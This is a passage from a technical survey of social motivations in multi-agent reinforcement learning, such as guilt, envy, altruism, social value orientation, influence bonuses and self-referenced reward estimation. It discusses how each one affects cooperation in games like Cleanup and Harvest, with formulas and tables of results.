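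The baseline agents learned only from extrinsic reward, so they had no reason to press any of these buttons, and they behaved accordingly. Agents with guilt pressed the buttons that helped their neighbours significantly more often than the baseline agents did, even when this meant giving up their own apples. Agents with envy pressed the button that removed their neighbours' apples.

The main experiments tested the effects of adding guilt or envy to the reward in groups of five agents playing Cleanup and Harvest. The baseline agents did not find a good outcome for the group in either game.

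| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | large improvement when all five have it | small improvement when all five have it |
| Envy | no improvement | large improvement, even when one of the five has it |

In Cleanup, two of the five guilty agents regularly removed large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent with guilt soon learns that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce it, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. This works without fines, but a large proportion of the group must have guilt, because selfish agents can otherwise stay in the field and collect apples while others clean.

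However, guilt does not fully explain why the same two agents keep cleaning. An agent that has spent a long time at the river is probably behind all the others, in which case its guilt term is zero. It may keep cleaning because it has learned that it too will eventually get fewer apples if it stops.

Envy doesn't help in Cleanup because it gives nobody a direct reason to clean. An agent at the river sees others earning more reward, and it can reduce its envy by returning to the field or by fining them. Fines make staying in the field less attractive, but a fined agent still has to discover that it should go to the river and clean.

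In Harvest, envious agents fined others that overate. Overeating puts an agent ahead immediately, so the fine tends to come soon after the act and in the same place. The fined agent needs to learn only that eating quickly in such a place leads to a fine, which is much easier than learning to clean. Guilt is less useful here because it does not track the damage an agent does. An agent can incur guilt by getting ahead on a dense patch that will soon recover, while an agent that eats the last apple of a patch may be behind everyone and incur none. Hughes and colleagues describe guilt in this game as a noisy signal, since it depends on an arrangement of apples that keeps changing.

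The success of a single envious agent in Harvest resembles that of Fehr and Schmidt's lone enforcer. A fine that takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target has a c of only 0.02. In a five-player public-goods game with punishment at this ratio, an enforcer would need an α of only about 0.09, although it would still need enough guilt to contribute itself. The fining beam's small penalty to its user is probably an important part of the Harvest result.

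The fines also cancelled much of the gain in collective return that the agents made by eating many more apples than the baseline group. The worked example suggests one reason. A trailing agent can close a gap of 4 points only with a fine of 50, which leaves the leader 45 points behind the agent that fired and 46 behind each of the other three. If the leader is also envious, its envy is then 5/4 × 183, or about 229 per step, which gives it a powerful motive to fire back.

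### A later test with different agents

Mohamed and colleagues tried the same subjective reward with PPO on different maps. The table gives the average collective return over eight runs, with 95 per cent intervals.

| | Selfish agents | Inequity-averse agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, five agents | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 |
| Commons Harvest, seven agents | 211 ± 2 | −1,935 ± 4,576 |

The Clean Up result supports the original finding. The poorest agent's return also rose, from about 5 to 96. The benefit was large with three agents, but groups of seven earned 345 with inequity aversion and 313 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

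Guilt also had to be weak. With a strong guilt penalty, the agents stopped eating, and Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the trace caused this. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner's work will soon bring it apples. An agent with enough guilt responds by leaving apples uneaten, which resembles burning money, a behavior that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out by requiring β to be below 1. For groups of three and seven, the best setting that Mohamed and colleagues found had a β of 0.03 and no envy.

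In Commons Harvest, the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The negative total must come from fines, and the very wide interval shows that the fighting was much worse in some runs than in others. These groups differed from the 2018 groups in size, map and learning algorithm, and the experiment does not isolate which difference caused the failure. Still, it shows that envy can be much worse than selfishness, at least when every agent is envious and loses only 1 point for fining another in retaliation.

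### An early warning of later harm

Hughes and colleagues also asked why inequity aversion helps. It might change the agents' goals, so that defecting no longer brings a net benefit, or it might give them an earlier signal that they are doing harm. Hughes and colleagues call Cleanup and Harvest *intertemporal* social dilemmas, meaning that some defecting policy earns an agent the most over the next few steps, whatever the others do. They compare inequity aversion to an "early warning system". Guilt penalizes a defector while it is defecting, long before the damage appears. Envy does this indirectly, by prompting other agents to fine the defector soon after the act.

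To test this, they delayed the social part of the reward, which was guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both games. In Cleanup, the collective return was no higher than without guilt, and in Harvest, envy no longer led agents to police overeating effectively.

This is good evidence that timing matters. A delayed penalty still lowers the agent's total subjective reward, so the delay should have had less effect if only the total mattered. Inequity aversion therefore seems to work partly by improving credit assignment. It helps with late payoffs as well as with the conflict between the agents' interests, two of the causes of collapse identified earlier.

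The test does not show that the warning is enough by itself, because delaying the penalty removes the warning but can also mislead the agent. An agent that overeats and receives the guilt penalty only after walking to the river may learn to avoid the river. A potential-based bonus could help test whether the warning is enough, because it can give an agent early information without changing which policies are best for it. If such a bonus restored cooperation among selfish agents, they would have needed only the warning.

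### The short-term payoff argument

The supplement to the 2018 paper gives a theoretical account of the same idea but swaps the symbols, using α for guilt and β for envy. The formulas below follow the main text, with α for envy and β for guilt.

Consider a large group of N agents, x of which cooperate. Over a short period each cooperator earns c and each defector earns d, which is larger. The average reward in the group is

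R̄ = d − (d − c) · x/N

Cooperators are never ahead, so guilt leaves their payoff at c. A defector is ahead of the average by (d − c) · x/N, and its payoff becomes

d − β(d − c) · x/N

A defector's guilt penalty grows as more agents cooperate. Cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting once the fraction of the group that cooperates, x/N, exceeds 1/β. With a β of 2, that threshold is half the group, and below it defecting still gives the higher reward. As in the Stag Hunt, guilt can sustain cooperation but cannot start it. This fits the finding that guilt works only when much of the group has it.

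Hughes and colleagues require only that β be positive, but the two payoffs cannot cross unless β is above 1, and the experiments used 0.05. That value can be reconciled with the threshold if β in this argument stands for the total guilt that accumulates while a reward remains in the trace. The total was 1 in the earlier example, where γλ was 0.95, and a slower-fading trace would raise it above 1.

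Envy lowers the payoff of cooperators, who are behind the average, but it also leads them to fine others. Hughes and colleagues assume that the fines fall mainly on defectors, and represent the two effects with separate weights:

cooperator: c − α_C (d − c)(1 − x/N)

defector: d − α_D (d − c)(1 − x/N)

In the second line, α_D measures the harm done by fines, not envy among defectors. Cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting when (α_D − α_C)(1 − x/N) is greater than 1. If the difference between the weights is 2, this holds until half the group cooperates. Beyond that point, envy and fines are too weak to deter defectors. The group should therefore settle at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in Chicken, and it can get there even if everyone starts by defecting.

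According to Hughes and colleagues, guilt succeeds in Cleanup and envy in Harvest because of what agents learn first in each game. In Cleanup, the first behaviour they learn produces several cooperators, which allows guilt to begin to take effect. In Harvest, they first learn to defect, so envious agents have defectors to fine.

The argument for guilt is more convincing than the argument for envy, because its result follows directly from the preference. Much of the result for envy depends on the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues support this assumption by arguing that the behaviour that keeps an agent away from an enforcer may itself be cooperative, and that enforcers may avoid firing at one another for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible in Harvest, but the later beam fights show that agents sometimes fine others who have not overeaten.

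### Limits and the choice of weights

Hughes and colleagues note that selfish partners can exploit guilty agents, which is why nearly the whole group needs to have guilt. They also note that the agents respond to past outcomes without predicting what others will earn, which causes problems when rewards depend heavily on chance. An agent may then feel guilty about its own good luck or fine another agent for having good luck. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which uses inequity-averse agents as a baseline, describes them as having "backward views".

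The designer must still decide how many agents get each motive, which is especially difficult when some agents can earn more than others. Hughes and colleagues expect that large, complex games will need a combination of methods.

The designer also has to choose the weights, usually by trying many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the guilt weight from human data instead. They used data on 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and regularly rated their own happiness. They set the guilt weight at 1.118, which was how much further a person's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when the person, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

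Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery. An agent that chose the lottery lost reward in proportion to how far its partner's result fell below the lottery's average. This kind of guilt is different from a dislike of being ahead.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People | 48.4% |

The close match with people is weak support for the method. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with several times as much. The estimate is also in points on a happiness scale, so it may not be the right number for multiplying lottery payoffs. Each weight had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the difference between 1 and 1.118.

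### Envy as a motive to punish

Envy does not always promote cooperation. In the button game, envious agents destroyed their neighbours' apples without gaining any themselves. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, envy makes people less willing to contribute unless they can punish free-riders. Envy helped in Harvest because overeating put an agent ahead of the others, who could fine it while losing little themselves. Envy gave them a reason to use the fine. Selfish agents had no such reason, because they lost a point for each hit and got no immediate benefit.

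Envy is also a crude guide to whom to punish, because it depends on how much an agent has earned, regardless of what the agent did to earn it. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that inequity aversion may treat a cooperator and a defector alike if they have the same rewards. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) used a version of Harvest where some agents earned three times as much per apple as others, and found that envy made the low earners stop moving.

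If a designer mainly wants agents to enforce a rule, it is more direct to reward them for fining those who break it. The designer then has to define overeating in advance, whereas an envy term can be computed from the agents' rewards alone. The size of the fine also matters. In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, enforcers would take just enough from a free-rider to bring its payoff down to their own, but they never have to because the threat is enough to prevent free-riding. Learning agents have to experience some fines before they can respond to the threat, and in Harvest each fine lowers the group's total reward by 51 points.

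## Altruism, social influence and other hand-written motivations

Guilt and envy respond to gaps between rewards, and an agent can close a gap by lowering another agent's reward. Researchers have also tried altruism, which makes an agent value what others earn, and social influence, which makes it value changing what others do. These motives address different obstacles to cooperation, so one that helps an agent in a Stag Hunt may leave it open to exploitation in a prisoner's dilemma.

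### Prosocial reward and the fear of being let down

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested a simple kind of altruism. In a pair, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = (1 − α) Rᵢ + α Rⱼ

where α is its level of prosociality. An agent with an α of 0 is selfish, and an agent with an α of 0.5 values its partner's reward as highly as its own. If both agents have the same α, they learn from the same rewards as under reward exchange with s = 1 − α. Peysakhovich and Lerer were especially interested in what happens when only one agent is prosocial, because a designer may control just one of the two.

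In their Stag Hunt, each player chooses between hunting and foraging. Two hunters get h each and two foragers get m each. If only one player hunts, the hunter gets g and the forager gets c, where h > c ≥ m > g. A player should hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability above

p* = [ (m − g) − α(c − g) ] / (h + m − g − c)

In one set of experiments, h was 2 and both m and c were 1. If a lone hunter loses 2 points, a selfish player has to be 75 per cent sure that its partner will hunt before it does so itself, while a player with an α of 0.5 needs to be only 37.5 per cent sure. The prosocial player gives less weight to its own loss from hunting alone, and it also takes into account its partner's loss if the partner hunts alone.

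The players learn to hunt if both start above their thresholds, because each sees the other hunting and becomes more confident, and they learn to forage if both start below. If all starting beliefs are equally likely, two selfish players in this example both start below their thresholds, and so are certain to end up foraging, in 9/16 of cases. Making one of them prosocial halves that to 9/32. When one player starts above its threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on how quickly each learns.

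In the learning experiments, making one agent prosocial helped a pair almost as much as making both prosocial. In a Stag Hunt, a selfish partner has a reason to hunt when the other agent does, because hunting is then its best reply, and both earn more. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner earns most by defecting, and a sufficiently prosocial agent keeps cooperating with it for 0 points, as in the earlier example. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this danger and suggest that agents in such games use strategies that cooperate only under certain conditions. They add that even in a Stag Hunt, an agent does better to be selfish if its partner cannot learn to hunt.

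A single prosocial agent has less effect in some larger groups. When five agents played in a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly improved the odds that everyone hunted, but one prosocial agent had little effect when all five were connected to one another. In another game, five players each chose how much effort to put into a project whose success depended on the smallest contribution. They coordinated poorly even when all were prosocial. A player that raises its effort alone in this game lowers its own reward and helps nobody, so even an altruistic player has no reason to do it.

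Altruism also doesn't help an agent find a behaviour that it rarely tries. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a version of the Stag Hunt on a 5 × 5 grid, where a stag was worth 5 points to each agent if both stepped on it at once. The stag chased the nearest agent, which usually touched it alone during early random play and lost points. Even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag, so making only one agent prosocial helped little. Making one agent prosocial helped more in a game where a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it and a mature plant gave 2 points to both. Random play often led agents to mature plants, and once one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too.

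Changing the learning rule can have a similar effect to changing the reward. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), pairs of agents in a Stag Hunt reached mutual cooperation from 27.0 per cent of starting policies with ordinary learning, and from 42.6 per cent when the algorithm accounted for how each agent's partner was learning.

### A preferred split of the rewards

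Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for a person's preferred way of dividing rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, represented it as an angle:

θ(R) = arctan( r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ )

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · | θ_target − θ(R) |

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the others, and w sets the strength of the motive. The angle uses rewards smoothed over time, like those Hughes and colleagues used for inequity aversion. If an agent earns 4 points and the others average 2, the angle is about 27°. A target of 45° means earning the same as the others, and a target of 90° means all the reward goes to them.

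The angle depends only on the ratio between the rewards. A 45° agent has no social penalty whether everyone earns 1 point or 100, so its social motive resembles inequity aversion more than concern for the group's total. An agent with a target of 0° isn't quite purely selfish either, because the formula penalises it whenever the others earn something.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around an average with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. A patch is lost for good when an agent eats its last apple.

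| Population | HarvestPatch, collective return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, collective return | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

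The uniform altruists did well as a group but shared the rewards very unequally. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while most worked for the others' benefit. McKee and colleagues regard this as a form of the lazy agent problem.

They therefore also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Cleanup it was 14.4 and 4.2. They credit the variety of targets for the difference. However, the uniform populations had targets of only 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed ones included averages of 60° and 75°, where returns were high. At 45°, the only average both kinds of population shared, mixing the targets barely changed the collective return. Strong but incomplete altruism may therefore explain much of the benefit. A wider spread of targets slightly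 raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

The targets did change behaviour in sensible ways. In two mixed populations with an average target of 75°, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple of a patch alone and to keep their distance from other agents. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and went to the river more often while there were still apples to eat.

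### Adding fairness to altruism

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) also reports that altruism can lead to very unequal results. In a side experiment, each of five agents learned from its own reward plus a weighted sum of the others' rewards. A weight of 0.85 gave the highest collective return in both Cleanup and Harvest. But in every Cleanup group that earned more than 20 points in total, at least one agent earned nothing or lost points.

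*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* adds a preference for equality to altruism. For two agents with positive returns, each learns from

u = ( α R_self^ρ + (1 − α) R_other^ρ )^(1/ρ)

In this formula α is the weight on the agent's own return, so a lower α means more altruism. When ρ is 1, u is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, unequal results become less attractive. With an α of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.2, the agent assigns a value of 10 to a result where both agents get 10 points. If it gets nothing and its partner gets 20, the value is 0.7⁵ × 20, or about 3.4, whereas a purely altruistic agent with the same α would value this result at 14. The formula uses future returns, so the agent considers who will be better off, whereas an inequity-averse agent compares past rewards.

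The paper compared this reward with others in two-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, the beam that removes waste failed half the time. The table gives rewards per time step for the pair, and the Cleanup figures are averages over ten runs.

| Agents | Reward in Cleanup | Equality in Cleanup | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
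| Team reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

In Cleanup, pairs with a team reward cleaned almost as much as pairs with both motives, but one agent did all the cleaning. The team-reward pairs also got fewer apples for the same amount of cleaning.

In this comparison, the team reward represents altruism alone and inequity aversion represents fairness alone. But the inequity-averse agents also took past rewards into account, so further tests that varied one motive at a time are more informative. In Cleanup, more altruistic agents cleaned more, until extreme altruism made both the work and the rewards very unequal. A stronger preference for fairness hardly changed the amount of cleaning, but the agents divided it more evenly. In Harvest, enough altruism prevented overharvesting, while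 fairness had no clear effect until it was very strong, and even then did not fully solve the problem. Equality was already high in Harvest, where two agents can strip the map while earning the same amount.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, combined altruism and fairness by taking logarithms:

uᵢ = log Rᵢ + α Σ_{j≠i} log Rⱼ

On a logarithmic scale, doubling a small return counts as much as doubling a large one, so the agent gives more weight to each point that goes to a poor agent. Xu and colleagues show that in two-player dilemmas where players have a reason to exploit a cooperator, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when α reaches

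α = log(T/R) / log(R/S)

where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

The logarithm changes which motive to defect is easier to overcome. It requires positive payoffs, so the payoffs here are 6, 4, 2 and 1, each 1 higher than in the usual prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how much weight an agent must give its partner's payoff before cooperation becomes its best reply.

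| | Against a cooperator (greed) | Against a defector (fear) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary altruism | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic altruism | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Ordinary altruism removes the fear first, as reward exchange did, while logarithmic altruism removes the greed first, which produces a Stag Hunt. Logarithmic altruism makes exploiting a poor partner less attractive, but the agent still has an incentive to avoid becoming poor itself. The logarithmic thresholds depend on the number added to the payoffs. Adding 11 to each original payoff instead of 1 would raise the threshold for greed from 0.29 to about 0.55 but leave the ordinary one unchanged.

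In Cleanup with seven agents, groups that gave everyone's logarithmic return equal weight ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for groups that learned from the sum of the rewards. Only two agents in the summed-reward groups learned to harvest. An α of 0.7 worked better than equal weights, while groups with an α of 0.2 collected fewer apples. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, with 100-step episodes, so the summed-reward groups might have caught up later. Xu and colleagues also note that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to create much scarcity.

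### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques and colleagues' main proposal was to reward agents for influencing one another. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and an influence bonus:

c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) p(ã | s_j) ]

For each other agent j, the first distribution gives the probabilities of j's possible actions after agent k has acted. The second averages those probabilities over all the actions k could have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose k is equally likely to move or stand still, and j goes left with a probability of 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if it does not. The average probability of j going left is then 0.5, and the bonus for moving is

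0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The bonus is 0 if j would have done the same whatever k did. By the definition used so far, the bonus is an intrinsic motivation but not a social preference, because it doesn't depend on how well j is doing.

Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the influence bonus with five agents. In the basic version, the training program had access to the other agents' policies, and some agents influenced others that acted after them. In the second, the bonus rewarded influence through messages instead of actions. In the third, which did not need access to other agents' policies, each agent learned to predict the others and estimated its own influence from those predictions.

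| Collective return | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with predictions of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than selfish agents, but none did best in both games. The figures come from the best settings the researchers found. In Harvest, they also left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because fewer harvesters make the resource easier to sustain.

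The influence bonus can help a group because agents have a reason to respond to useful information. In one Cleanup run, an agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. They changed course because this helped them find food, and the first agent gained influence as a result. In the experiments with messages, agents that were more open to influence also earned more extrinsic reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The bonus also gives an agent immediate feedback while apples are still many steps away.

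A bonus for influencing other agents can make an agent helpful by accident. In a small test, one agent could either eat from an endless supply of apples or first release another agent from a box. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence bonus did so in 88 per cent of episodes. A free agent has more ways to respond than a trapped one, so releasing it increases the first agent's influence. The same bonus might also reward blocking another agent's path, if that changes what the blocked agent does.

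Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative. They consider influence through messages safer than influence through actions, because the listener learns only from its own extrinsic reward and can ignore a message that does not help it. They add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that a liar would lose its influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the influence bonus does not depend on whether the influence benefits anyone. *MAGIC* (2026) criticises a later method, which rewards influence measured over a single step, for missing delayed effects and failing to distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones.

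Some designers want agents to influence others in harmful ways. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains language-model agents to play Werewolf, in which a few players secretly form a hostile team, the wolves. The training rewards messages that move other players towards an outcome the speaker intends. Ordinary players earn this reward by persuading others to vote out a wolf, and wolves can earn it by making innocent players suspect one another.

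### Preferences for training only

A designer can also give social preferences to an agent's training partners and leave the agent itself selfish. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did this in grid versions of three two-player games. The partners' target angles ranged from −15°, which is mildly competitive, to 75°, and their reward was a simpler weighted sum:

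r̂ᵢ = rᵢ cos θ + r̄₋ᵢ sin θ

In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent trained with these varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while one trained only with selfish partners always defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, the varied partners mostly cooperated or defected regardless of what the learner did, so the selfish agent learned that its best reply was to defect against all of them. When Madhushani and colleagues tested the agents with unfamiliar partners, varied training raised the score only from 0.856 to 0.876 in the Stag Hunt and lowered it in the other two games.

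To cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner needs partners that respond to its behaviour. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, found a way to produce them without programming a strategy such as tit-for-tat. At the start of each training episode, the program divides the agents into random groups and draws new sharing weights within each group. Agent i then learns from

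rᵢ′ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j's reward, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The agents see these weights only with random noise added. The amount of noise varies separately for each agent, and each agent knows how uncertain its own information is. An agent that does not know whether its partner cares about it has to judge from what the partner does. In some episodes an agent also meets an earlier version of one of the policies.

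After training, Baker tested the agents with no sharing and no uncertainty, so each cared only about its own reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, the chance of another round during training was always 90 per cent. By the earlier formula for grim trigger, cooperation can be an equilibrium if that chance is at least 50 per cent. Agents trained only on their own reward still learned to defect. Agents trained with random preferences learned to cooperate with one another. They also defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

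The private uncertainty was essential. When all the agents saw the same noisy weights, they learned to defect. When they saw different weights but had the same level of uncertainty, they cooperated but often let defectors exploit them. Using earlier versions of the policies as partners also made reciprocity much more stable.

When three agents took turns playing in pairs, each could watch a future partner play someone else. The agents usually defected against a partner they had only seen defecting, which is a simple form of reputation. In another game, five agents earned points by choosing one another as partners, and they formed lasting pairs. Baker also tested three agents in a simulated world with enough food for two, which showed that reciprocity within a team can be very bad for those outside it. Two agents often teamed up and kept the third away from the food, and in some groups a single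 agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode.

Baker did not tell the agents to reciprocate, track reputations or form teams, but supplied much else, including random groups, sharing weights, private noise, old partners, and agents that had memory and could see one another's past choices. These choices impose a strong prior on training, even though the finished agents have no social preference in their reward. In Cleanup and Harvest, training with random sharing weights also led to cooperation, but uncertainty about the weights made no important difference.

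### Which obstacle each motive removes

| Motive | Obstacle it mainly removes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial reward | Fear | A selfish partner can exploit it where greed remains |
| Social value orientation | Greed, if the targets are high enough | Identical altruists may share rewards very unequally |
| Altruism with fairness | Greed, and an uneven division of work | The designer has to set two strengths |
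| Social influence | Poor exploration and coordination | It does not make harming others costly |
| Randomised preferences | Poor exploration of reciprocal strategies | The game must have a cooperative equilibrium for selfish agents |

Fear is the easiest of these obstacles to remove by changing one agent, because in a Stag Hunt, once that agent cooperates, its partner gains by cooperating too. To remove greed, a designer has to change the reward of every agent that would otherwise exploit the rest, or give the others a way to respond to exploitation. If the game is repeated, giving agents random preferences during training can teach them to respond.

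Altruism can also help with late consequences if they reach other agents first. Suppose an agent in Cleanup removes some waste, another agent eats the resulting apple 20 steps later, and the cleaner gets its own apple only after 100 steps. With a γ of 0.99, the cleaner's own apple is worth 0.37 at the time of cleaning. If the cleaner values the other agent's reward half as much as its own, the other agent's apple adds 0.41, so even moderate altruism more than doubles the incentive to clean. In Harvest, overeating harms the other agents no sooner than it harms the one that overeats, so altruism makes the later loss larger without bringing it forward. Guilt or a target angle can penalise the agent sooner, because both compare recent rewards.

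## What social motivations need to observe and how they fail

The motivations in the last two sections, and most experiments on them, rest on assumptions that can fail. All the motivations except the influence bonus depend on other agents' rewards, which a simulation can supply but which are private outside it. Mohamed and colleagues point out, for example, that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to share their objectives with one another. Guilt and envy also depend on the agents being alike, so that a gap in reward means somebody is taking too much. Most experiments test these motivations in groups that trained together, and judge them mainly by the group's total reward.

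### Estimating other agents' rewards

People can't see how rewarding an experience is for somebody else, but they can imagine themselves in that person's place. Mohamed and colleagues give agents a simple version of this ability, which they call self-reference. During training, each agent has access to what the others observe and do, but not to their rewards. It then takes four steps:

1. It trains a model fᵢ to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
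2. It applies the model to another agent's experience, r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′), which estimates the reward it would have received in agent j's place.
3. It adds up these estimates in a fading trace for each agent, as inequity-averse agents do with true rewards.
4. It uses the traces in an ordinary social preference, such as altruism or inequity aversion.

Once an agent has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point, it will estimate that another agent earns about 1 point for eating one. But an agent that always cleans would soon forget what eating is worth, so each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and continues to train its model on them.

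A trace makes agents that have just cleaned the river seem worse off than they are. An optional *look-ahead* corrects this by adding the future reward that agent i's own critic predicts from agent j's position.

The social preference can go into the reward, as usual, or into the policy update, which normally depends only on how the agent's own results compare with its critic's predictions. An altruistic agent can instead weight each action by

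Ψᵢ = qᵢᵢ + α · (average of qᵢⱼ over the other agents)

where qᵢᵢ measures how much better than predicted things went for agent i, and qᵢⱼ measures the same for agent j, as judged by i's reward model and critic. The agent's reward itself does not change.

Mohamed and colleagues tested these designs in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a small game called Escape Room. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, a door opens if at least three agents pull a lever at the same step. Each of them loses 1 point, and every agent at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 17 (2 × 10 − 3), when three agents pull the lever and the other two are at the door, but a selfish agent has no reason to pull the lever. The table gives average collective returns over eight runs.

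| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Altruism, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Altruism, self-referenced, in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion, self-referenced, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 271 |

Self-referenced agents learned to cooperate in Escape Room and Clean Up about as well as agents with access to true rewards. In Commons Harvest, self-referenced altruists earned about twice as much as selfish agents and ate their apples about four times later on average, but altruists with true rewards earned considerably more. The reward model had the most difficulty in this game. It relied on image features the policy had learned for other purposes, and the 50-point fine dominated what it learned.

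In the Clean Up comparison, only the self-referenced agents had the look-ahead, so their higher return does not show that estimates work better than true rewards for inequity aversion. The look-ahead roughly doubled their return, so without it they would have earned less than the agents with true rewards. In groups of seven, however, self-referenced agents earned 1,069 even without the look-ahead, compared with 345 for agents with true rewards. The experiments do not explain this difference.

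The method that uses the estimates in the policy update averages over all the other agents, so the benefit to any one of them counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room with twelve agents, altruists that used this method earned nothing, while agents with self-referenced inequity aversion in their reward still reached the best possible total.

### What self-reference still requires

Self-reference removes the need to share rewards, but the agents still need one another's observations during training. This requirement is modest when every agent sees the whole map. If agents see only their surroundings, each must also receive the others' views, and rival car manufacturers might be as reluctant to share camera footage as to share objectives.

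Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that saw only a 15 × 15 window. Self-referenced altruists still earned about 1,280 in Clean Up, but inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing. The look-ahead caused this failure. It also reduced the return of inequity-averse agents with true rewards from 573 to zero, and the agents' reward estimates still had correlations of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. Each agent's critic had learned to value positions from the agent's own window, so it inaccurately valued windows that showed other parts of the map.

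Self-reference also assumes that the same events are rewarding for everyone. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the others. Self-referenced agents could not detect the difference, but the poorest agent in their groups still earned more than the poorest in groups that knew the true rewards. It earned 101 points instead of 1 with altruism, and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion. In every group, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, and so earned about twice as much. Even agents that knew the true rewards did not correct for the difference, so the experiment can't show whether self-reference would mislead agents that would otherwise have corrected for it.

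### When equal rewards are the wrong goal

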